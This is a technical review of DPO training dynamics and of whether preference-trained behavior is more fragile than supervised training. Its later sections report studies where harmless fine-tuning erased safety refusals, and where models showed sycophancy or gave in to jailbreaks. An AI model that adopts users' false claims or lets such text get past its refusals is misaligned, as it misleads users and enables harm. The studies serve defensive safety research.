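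Kruzhilov estimates the β at which this constant halves Adam's steps. This β was about 10⁻⁵ at the start of training for one model on HH-RLHF and below 10⁻⁶ for the Qwen model on UltraFeedback, and it fell further as the gradients grew. Common values of β, from 0.01 to 0.2, are at least roughly a thousand times higher. So β hardly affects the size of Adam's early steps, and the peak in the SGD runs is a poor guide to where an ordinary DPO run would have one.

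Adam cancels only a scale factor shared by all the gradients, so pairs with a larger β than others still count for more in each update.

### Equal losses, different policies

The DPO loss depends on β and the margin Δ only through their product. A margin of 100 at β = 0.01 gives the same loss (0.313) as a margin of 50 at β = 0.02, although training has changed the first policy's log-ratio twice as much. In the HelpSteer3 runs, the mean margin was close to 15 at both β = 0.0005 and β = 0.2. A margin of 15 gives a loss of 0.689 at the lower β and 0.049 at the higher, so a developer judging by the loss would think that the first run had learned almost nothing and the second almost everything.

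Kruzhilov also produced the opposite case by training the Qwen model on UltraFeedback with two settings, which gave matching losses but different policies. The results are averages over four seeds, and the win rates are length-corrected AlpacaEval win rates with another Qwen model as judge.

| β | Learning rate | Validation DPO loss | KL per token | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.521 | 0.81 | 48.6% |
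| 0.02 | 0.0005 | 0.522 | 0.28 | 62.4% |

The policy that stayed closer to the reference won far more often, even though the two runs had similar losses. The losses match because the product of β and the learning rate is the same in both runs, so the margins grow at about the same speed at first. The run with the larger β saturates sooner, and the other then catches up in βΔ. The match is only approximate and sometimes fails. On HH-RLHF, the validation losses of two such runs differed by up to 0.03.

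Kruzhilov's remedy is to divide the loss by β and shift it so that it starts at zero:

L = (1/β) log((1 + exp(−βΔ)) / 2).

Dividing the loss by β, a constant, doesn't move its minimum. The derivative becomes −σ(−βΔ), which starts at −1/2 for every β, so β no longer changes the size of the first steps. In the stopping model, the dead zone and the peak disappear. When Kruzhilov trained with this loss at β = 0.01 and 0.02, the final training losses were −17.5 and −9.0, so the difference between the policies was visible. As β approaches zero, the loss turns into −Δ/2, which pushes every margin up with the same force however large the margin gets.

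The new loss is a clearer way to write the DPO objective, and nobody should expect better models from it. Under SGD, it is identical to ordinary DPO with the learning rate divided by β. With matched learning rates and eight seeds on HelpSteer3, the length-corrected win rates were 54.7% for DPO and 55.5% for the new loss, not a significant difference.

### A narrow band in Mistral-7B

*The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026) reports much more abrupt effects of β. Pollanen trained fresh copies of three open models (Mistral-7B, LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-7B) with AdamW for 200 steps at each of 13 values of β from 0.0005 to 0.1. The tests, called probes, compare the log-probabilities per token of correct and incorrect answers, so a positive score means the model favors the correct one. Pollanen describes a larger β as stronger alignment pressure, which is the reverse of its textbook role.

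In Mistral-7B, the average score on logic was positive only in a narrow band:

| β | Logic score | Preference margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | −0.64 | 3.8 |
| 0.006 | −0.23 | 6.7 |
| 0.008 | +0.16 | 7.3 |
| 0.009 | −0.06 | 5.0 |
| 0.010 | +0.04 | 5.3 |
| 0.012 | +0.15 | 4.5 |
| 0.015 | −0.04 | 4.5 |
| 0.020 | −0.02 | 5.0 |
| 0.050 | −0.44 | 6.9 |

LLaMA-2-7B's logic score stayed negative, and Qwen-1.5-7B's scores changed smoothly. Pollanen likens the jump in Mistral-7B to a phase transition, such as water freezing.

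The broad hump in the table may well be real, but its sharp edges are doubtful because each entry comes from a single run. When Pollanen repeated the run at β = 0.006 with five seeds, the logic score had a standard deviation of about 0.13, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.18 for the difference between two single runs. Most of the ups and downs from 0.008 to 0.015 are no larger than that. Zero isn't a natural boundary either, because the score averages just three questions. At β = 0.010 the three scores were +2.38, −0.62 and −1.62, so the average was positive even though the model got two of the questions wrong.

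The theory gives no obvious reason for a jump. If the preference margins in the table are values of Δ, then βΔ averages less than 0.07 for every β up to 0.015. The loss is almost linear in that range, and AdamW cancels most of β's remaining effect. Chance events in training are then a more natural explanation than β for a change between β = 0.008 and β = 0.009.

The variation between seeds is the most striking evidence of fragility. At β = 0.006, the standard deviation of Mistral-7B's score for resisting false claims was 0.88, against 0.02 for LLaMA-2-7B. At β = 0.010, the single run in the main experiment scored +1.25 on the same measure, while the average over five seeds was −0.75. Two developers using the same data and settings but different seeds could reach opposite conclusions about whether the model goes along with falsehoods. But only two probes measure this ability, one about a flat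 earth and one about bad arithmetic, and Mistral-7B's scores on them tended to move in opposite directions as β changed.

### The margin as a measure of success

A developer might choose the β that gives the largest preference margin on the data. In LLaMA-2-7B, the correlation between this margin and the logic score across the 13 values of β was −0.91, so this choice would tend to give the worst logic score. Pollanen sees this as a case of Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being useful once people optimize it.

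A correlation measures how regular a relationship is, not how large the changes are. The changes here may be small, since Pollanen also describes the model's logic profile as flat. In Mistral-7B, the correlation was +0.27 for logic, but −0.70 for following formats and −0.64 for handling negation. A large margin therefore doesn't reliably show whether a model is good or bad.

Mistral-7B got its best score on GSM8K, a standard benchmark of grade-school math, at β = 0.02. Its logic score at that setting is listed in the results table as −0.02, close to the best in the sweep. Pollanen nevertheless calls the logic scores there strongly negative and concludes that the benchmark masks damage to reasoning.

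### Does the path matter?

Pollanen also asked whether a period of training at a higher β leaves a lasting mark. One group of Mistral-7B runs trained for 200 steps at β = 0.01. Another trained for 200 steps at β = 0.02 and then 200 more at β = 0.01. With five seeds per group, the average scores were:

| Ability | 0.01 only | 0.02, then 0.01 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | +0.29 | −0.12 | 0.03 |
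| Format | −0.76 | −1.02 | 0.02 |
| Resisting false claims | −0.75 | −1.71 | 0.11 |

Pollanen calls this hysteresis, meaning that a system's state depends on its history. But the second group had twice as much training, and more DPO of any kind might lower these scores. Pollanen writes as if the extra steps should have helped. A third group trained for 400 steps at β = 0.01 would have separated the effect of the higher β from that of longer training.

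The statistical evidence is also weak. A rank-based test of the logic result gives p = 0.0625, the lowest value such a test can produce with five pairs of runs. The scores are based on three probes for logic, four for format and two for false claims. The experiment shows that final scores depend on training history, which is unsurprising for runs that stop far from the optimum, but it doesn't show that a high β causes damage that a lower one can't repair.

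### Varying β by batch or by pair

Since DPO uses the same β for easy and difficult pairs, several groups let it vary. Wu and colleagues motivate their method, β-DPO, with an experiment on Pythia-1.4B, a small open model. On ordinary HH-RLHF pairs, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the win rate from 42% to 33%. When they replaced the rejected answers with a small model's output, which made the two answers in each pair differ more, a higher β helped.

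β-DPO therefore raises β for batches with large margins:

β_batch = β₀ [1 + a(M − M₀)],

where M is the batch's average of β₀Δ, M₀ is a running average of M, and a sets the strength of the adjustment. The method also leaves out a fifth of each batch, mostly pairs with unusual margins. With Pythia-2.8B, varying β raised the win rate on HH-RLHF from 51.5% to 55.2%, and adding the filter raised it to 57.1%. With Pythia-1.4B, the figures were 42.8%, 43.5% and 48.7%, so most of the gain appeared only with the filter.

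Applying the same rule to each pair separately lowered the win rate. On a dataset in which 40% of the pairs had the artificial rejected answers, the win rate was 29% with ordinary DPO, 35% with a β for each batch and 17% with a β for each pair. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to outliers, which receive extreme values of β. Averaging over a batch prevents this, but it also removes most of the signal. In randomly mixed batches of 64, the average margin varies only about an eighth as much as the margins of single pairs, and mostly by chance.

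Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, nevertheless successfully set β for each pair. Their method, ε-DPO, estimates the policy that a slightly smaller β would produce by moving the current policy's logits a little away from the reference model's, and the policy that a slightly larger β would produce by moving them a little closer. If either β would separate the two answers better than the current one, the pair gets that β. The method needs no extra runs of the model.

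ε-DPO turns out to give a higher β to pairs with small margins, the opposite of β-DPO's rule, and both papers report gains. The disagreement comes from the double role of β. Wu and colleagues treat a higher β as a tighter penalty, suited to pairs that have little left to teach. Lee and colleagues point out that a higher β enlarges the gradient, which strengthens the signal from confusing pairs. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) classes both methods as dynamic calibration of the KL penalty, but in a run that stops early they also change how much each pair counts.

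On AlpacaEval, with correction for length, ε-DPO brought Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 46.4%, compared with 43.4% for β-DPO and 40.3% for DPO. Lee and colleagues took the figures for the other methods from earlier papers. In *AdaDPO*, Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on UltraFeedback with ordinary DPO at 16 combinations of β and the learning rate, and the best one also reached 46.4%. Their starting model scored 2.5 points higher than Lee and colleagues' did, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but tuning DPO carefully seems to help about as much as varying β.

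Chen and colleagues designed AdaDPO to push the preferred answer's probability up as strongly as it pushes the rejected one's down. It multiplies the preferred answer's β by exp(Δ), computed per token and capped. As with other losses that use unequal weights, the β log Z(x) terms no longer cancel, and DPO's derivation depends on that cancellation. AdaDPO beat DPO in 13 of the 16 combinations, and its best length-corrected win rate was 48.3%. On Arena-Hard, DPO's best run scored 42.9% and AdaDPO's scored 41.5%, a difference within the margin of error.

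He and colleagues fix each pair's β before training. Three commercial language models rate how large the difference between the two answers is and how confident they are that it is real, and the product of the two ratings sets β between 0.03 and 0.3. The rule is meant to make clear, important errors shape the policy more than matters of style, but at the optimum it works against this aim. A 99% preference at β = 0.3 requires a margin of 15, while a 75% preference at β = 0.03 requires 37. The rule can favor the important pairs only through their larger early updates.

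He and colleagues compared the method with ordinary DPO at the best of three values of β for each model. The best version of their method was 1.07 points ahead on Gemma-3-4B-IT and 0.10 ahead on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, but 0.61 behind on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 1.34 behind on Mistral-7B-Instruct. They chose that version by its scores on the same benchmark. The default version trailed DPO by 0.06 to 0.63 points on all three models for which they report it. It beat random values of β from the same range by 0.8 to 2.2 points, so the ratings carry some information. Using the ratings saves the developer a search over β for each new model but requires labeling the dataset.

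### What to measure besides the loss

To compare runs with different values of β, a developer needs quantities that don't contain β. The KL divergence per token, estimated on fresh answers from the policy, measures how far the policy has moved. The share of held-out pairs with a positive Δ shows whether training has changed the log-probabilities in the right direction, whatever the scale. Training software often reports the reward margin as βΔ, which depends on β, as the loss does, so it is better to record Δ itself.

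The mean of Δ can also mislead, because a few extreme pairs can dominate it. In Kruzhilov's runs at β = 0.0025, the mean was 152 and the median 87, and one pair in twenty had a margin above about 700. The log-probabilities of preferred and rejected answers need to be plotted separately, because Δ can grow while both fall.

Only tests of the model's answers can show whether a larger change is a better one. Pollanen recommends testing several kinds of ability and running at least three seeds near any setting that looks good. The scores for single questions are worth keeping, since their average can change sign when most of them don't. Each β also needs its own search for a learning rate. If the learning rate is fixed, a comparison of β values can also be a comparison of step sizes, and the best-scoring run may simply be the one that moved the right distance in the time available.

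## Is preference-trained behavior more fragile than supervised behavior?

Pollanen's Mistral-7B results varied widely between seeds, but supervised runs might have varied just as much. The same doubt applies to most reports of fragile preference training.

### What a fair test needs

To compare the two fairly, an experimenter should train one copy of a base model on comparisons and another on target answers. Both copies should learn the same behavior, ideally with the preferred answers from the comparisons as the supervised targets. They should perform equally well before undergoing the same disturbance. The experimenter should repeat everything with several seeds, since the result of a single run could be due to chance.

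Differences in starting performance are easy to overlook when comparing fragility. Suppose one model's refusal rate falls from 99% to 90% and another's from 90% to 50%. The log-odds of refusing fell by similar amounts, 2.4 for the first model and 2.2 for the second, although the second looks far more fragile. Even two models that both refuse every test prompt may start from different points, because their underlying probabilities of refusing can be very different.

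The answer also depends on which kind of fragility the test measures, since a method may do well on one kind and badly on another. Training can be unstable, so that small changes in seed or settings produce different models. The behavior can transfer poorly, holding on prompts like those in training but not on others. Or the behavior can seem secure until later fine-tuning erases it.

### Safety after harmless fine-tuning

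Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, tested how later fine-tuning affects safety training. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct extra safety training, either supervised (on 256 or about 10,000 examples) or with DPO at β = 0.1. They then fine-tuned each version on ordinary, harmless instructions and answers from the public Alpaca dataset. The table shows how often the models gave harmful responses to HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests.

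| Extra safety training | Before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| Supervised, 256 examples | 0% | 85.7% | 74.8% |
| Supervised, 10,000 examples | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% |
| DPO | 0% | 67.0% | 67.9% |

The DPO model's refusals collapsed, but so did those of both supervised models, and its figure after 100 examples was between theirs. The two supervised versions of another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reached 72.4% and 67.5%. If the pairwise loss alone made refusals fragile, the supervised models should have kept refusing.

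The experiment can't rank the two methods, though. The supervised safety training used different data, a learning rate twenty times that of DPO, and five passes instead of two. The two supervised results differ from each other by 26 points, more than either differs from DPO. Meta had also used DPO in training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so none of these models is purely supervised. A cleaner test would start from a model with no preference training.

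The disturbance was also severe. Although it took only 25 updates, it changed all the weights, and the 10,000-example Llama model's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 63% to 47%. General damage can't fully explain the harmful responses, because the corresponding Qwen model lost only five points on MMLU and still responded harmfully to two-thirds of the requests. When Guo and colleagues trained small adapters instead of all the weights, the harmful-response rates of the two supervised Llama models rose only to 24.5% and 11.0%. How they fine-tuned the models afterwards therefore mattered more than whether they had used DPO or supervised training for safety.

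Guo and colleagues argue that the fine-tuned model still recognizes harmful requests, but its last layers no longer turn this recognition into a refusal. This explanation doesn't involve comparisons. Copying the final layer's activations from the safe model into the damaged one restored 97% of the lost preference for refusal words over compliant ones. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the final layer's activations almost completely determine the next token. Stronger evidence is that ten safety examples brought the harmful-response rate back to 0% after the 100-example fine-tuning. Starting the answer with an apology cut the 10,000-example Llama model's rate from 59.6% to 2.1%. They ran the internal analysis on a supervised model, so it isn't known whether the DPO model fails in the same way.

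Likelihood displacement could make DPO refusals easier to disrupt, because a DPO loss near zero doesn't guarantee that the preferred answer is likely, whereas a supervised loss near zero does. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) also proves this difference. But the DPO model refused every request before the disturbance, so most of its probability must have been on refusals of some kind. Guo and colleagues did not track the probabilities of preferred answers, and displacement could not explain why the supervised models collapsed too.

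### Sycophancy and jailbreaks

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares the two kinds of training under more closely matched conditions. Sycophancy means choosing a wrong answer because the user suggested it, and a jailbreak is text added to a harmful request to get around a model's refusal. In consistency training, the model first answers the plain prompt. Supervised training then teaches it to give the same answer when the prompt contains the suggestion or the jailbreak. DPO used this answer as the preferred one and the model's own response to the altered prompt as the rejected one. The two methods therefore shared their prompts and their source of target answers. An ordinary supervised baseline used answers from older models.

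The table shows how often each model avoided the user's wrong suggestion on MMLU questions, none of which were in the training data.

| Model | Before | Supervised, older answers | DPO | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.8% | 72.0% | 61.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 64.0% | 66.1% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 73.0% | 72.5% | 79.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 70.3% | 71.9% | 80.0% |
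| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 81.4% | 73.0% | 89.2% |

DPO was the best method for the smallest model but the worst for Gemini 2.5 Flash, where it increased sycophancy. Gemini's accuracy on the plain questions hardly changed (90.3% before DPO, 89.6% after), so the model had not lost the knowledge.

The rows are in order of starting performance, and DPO's benefit tends to shrink down the table, from a gain of 23 points to a loss of 13. The way Irpan and colleagues built the pairs may explain this. When a model already ignores most suggestions, its answers to the plain and altered prompts will usually agree. Labeling one of them as better then adds noise or even causes displacement, as with the pairs of two refusals in Razin and colleagues' experiment. Consistency training avoids this problem because repeating a good answer does no harm. But this explanation rests on five models, and Irpan and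 colleagues did not test it by removing the pairs whose answers agreed.

DPO did better against jailbreaks. The researchers added jailbreaks to ClearHarm, a set of harmful requests. For Gemma 3 27B, DPO cut the jailbreak success rate from 76.4% to 5.6%, while consistency training cut it to 11.0%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, DPO cut the rate from 67.8% to 3.5%, and consistency training cut it to 2.9%. DPO was not clearly behind consistency training on any of the five models.

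Part of this resistance came from refusing more often in general. On 105 harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks, DPO models answered fewer than consistency-trained ones in all five cases. The largest gap was for Gemma 3 27B, which answered 76% after DPO and 89% after consistency training. Results on a second set of harmless prompts were mixed. Comparing the methods at equal rates of unnecessary refusal would be fairer. The confidence intervals account only for the choice of test prompts, so another training seed might change the ranking of methods with similar scores.

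### Transfer to unfamiliar requests

Preference training looks sturdier in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* by Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025), who further trained a supervised version of LLaMA-7B with several methods on the same mix of ordinary and safety data. The methods included ORPO, which combines a supervised term with a pairwise term and has no reference policy, and KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad. The table shows how often the models went along with harmful requests, first from the test split of the safety dataset used in training and then from two other datasets.

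| Method | Familiar source | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised start | 17.4% | 57.9% | 91.4% |
| ORPO | 7.4% | 39.0% | 50.1% |
| KTO | 4.5% | 31.2% | 37.1% |
| DPO | 1.9% | 12.6% | 2.6% |

The first row is weak evidence about supervised training, because the starting model had seen no safety data. ORPO is a better comparison, and Janiak and colleagues suggest that its supervised term may explain why it transferred worse than DPO. This is doubtful, because KTO has no supervised term and also transferred much worse than DPO. ORPO's learning rate was also eight times DPO's, which is another possible explanation.

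DPO and ORPO also differed on familiar requests, and this difference accounts for the whole gap between them on BeaverTails. Moving from familiar requests to BeaverTails raised the log-odds of complying with a harmful request by 2.0 for DPO and 2.1 for ORPO. DPO did have an advantage on DataAdvisor, where the increase was 0.3, compared with 2.5 for ORPO. Shared parameters could produce such a difference if the pairs of safe and unsafe answers lead the model to learn a general feature of harmful requests, but the experiment did not examine what the models had learned.

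*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) reports the opposite result. It tested whether models stay reliable when a prompt changes slightly, and DPO did worse than supervised training on the same prompts. Both methods used the same learning rate, which may have put DPO at a disadvantage because it often needs a much lower one. The preference pairs were also doubtful, because if none of the available answers failed the evaluation, the researchers labeled the longest as rejected. Some labels therefore penalized length rather than errors. The researchers suspect the way they built the data, but they did not train on better pairs to check.

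### When preference training comes second

In Guo and colleagues' experiment, supervised training erased safety behavior. Developers more often do supervised training first and preference training second, and the supervised behavior then tends to survive. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) measured models' stances on 550 questions about topics such as immigration and abortion. Supervised training on WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, raised the share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points in a three-billion-parameter Llama model. Most of the change came in the first tenth of training.

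They then applied DPO, SimPO and PPO, a reinforcement-learning method, using standard preference datasets. They give UltraFeedback figures for three topics, and DPO changed no stance on these by more than 13 points. They call the drift from all three methods minimal, but that understates the effect of SimPO, which raised support on climate change by 27 points.

Identifiability offers an explanation, since comparing two answers that take the same stance gives no information about which stance is better. Bhatia and colleagues found that most pairs in the standard datasets differ in style more than in stance. To test whether this was the cause, they built 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. Training on these pairs with DPO changed the models' stances much more, while PPO still hardly changed them. The choice of pairs therefore explains much of the earlier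 stability under DPO. This is one of the few experiments that tested a statistical mechanism by changing it.

DPO amplified a stance the supervised model already favored, but moved only partway toward one that model rarely expressed. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to a stronger training signal when the reference policy already gives the preferred answer a high probability. This explanation can't be right as stated, because the weight on every pair starts at β/2 whatever the reference probabilities. A simpler explanation is that a trained margin multiplies the odds. With only two possible answers, a margin of 3 multiplies them by about 20, which raises the preferred answer's probability from 50% to 95%, but from 2% to only 29%.

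Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reports a similar pattern in much larger models. Researchers applied only supervised fine-tuning to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared them with the production models. The scores were very close on tests of safety, alignment dilemmas and cheating on programming tasks. Supervised behavior apparently persisted through the later training stages, or those stages never trained against it. The researchers limit their conclusion to Gemini, and they didn't train a model on preferences alone to see whether its behavior would last as long.

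### Forgetting earlier skills

New training can also damage skills that have nothing to do with it. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, asked whether it matters more that a method pushes down bad answers or that it learns from the model's own current answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions with four methods, covering every combination of the two features:

| | Fixed answers from elsewhere | The model's own current answers |
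|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | Supervised training | 1–0 Reinforce |
| Correct and incorrect answers | SimPO | GRPO |

SimPO used the supervised targets as its preferred answers. To account for unequal performance on the new task, the researchers compared how much accuracy each method lost on older tasks for a given accuracy on the new one. SimPO forgot about as much as supervised training, and the two methods that learned from the model's own answers forgot less. So the amount of forgetting depended on where the answers came from, and adding rejected answers made little difference.

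This is strong evidence against the idea that the pairwise form causes forgetting, but it comes from SimPO, which, unlike DPO, has no reference policy. It also covers only skills the model had before preference training, so it doesn't show whether behavior learned from preferences survives later training.

Shenfeld and colleagues trace the difference to how far training moves the model from its starting point. In their language-model experiments, a curve based on the KL divergence from the starting model explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. They averaged this divergence over the starting model's answers, which is the reverse of the direction in the objective behind DPO. In a small image-recognition experiment, they chose supervised labels that kept the divergence as low as possible, and supervised training then caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

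*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship between KL divergence and lost performance. The correlation was 0.52, so KL divergence accounted for about 27% of the variation, and some policies with higher KL divergence lost less performance.

### Stability during training

Supervised training runs more predictably than preference training. In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) trained Pythia-2.8B separately with supervised training on preferred answers, DPO and reinforcement learning, then compared the resulting win rates with those each method should reach in theory. Supervised training matched its predicted win rate, DPO did so only with larger values of β, and reinforcement learning fell well short.

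The supervised prediction is easier to meet, because it is modest. Let W be the average probability that an answer beats one sampled from the starting model. Zhang and Ranganath prove that perfect supervised training on the winners gives, for each prompt, a win rate over the starting model of

1/2 + 2 Var(W),

where Var(W) is the variance of W over the starting model's answers. If the model gives two answers equally often and everyone prefers the first, W is 0.75 for one and 0.25 for the other, so the win rate is 62.5%. Even with a great many answers in a strict order that everyone agrees on, it is only two-thirds. DPO with a small β aims much higher, and its shortfall there fits the earlier account of runs that stop before the optimum. The experiment varied β but not training time, so it tests that account only in part. Nor does a falling loss guarantee progress under either method, since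 Zhang and Ranganath show that both the DPO loss and the supervised loss can improve while the win rate gets worse.

DPO can make a model's answers more consistent once training is over. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) compared supervised and DPO versions of models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters on formal reasoning problems. DPO raised the share of problems that a model solved on all four attempts, by 1.2 percentage points for the largest model. It hardly changed which problems the models could solve at least once. At 4 billion parameters, both versions solved 7,213 problems, the DPO version alone solved another 25, and the supervised version alone solved another 8. DPO may have concentrated probability on answers the model already gave, as the theory predicts for a small β. But DPO was an additional training stage, and more supervised training might have had the same effect.

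Consistency across one trained model's attempts is different from consistency across training runs, and direct comparisons of the second kind are hard to find. Guo and colleagues average their supervised results over two seeds without giving the spread, so it is unclear whether the differences between DPO's 67% and the supervised 60% and 86% are larger than chance would produce.
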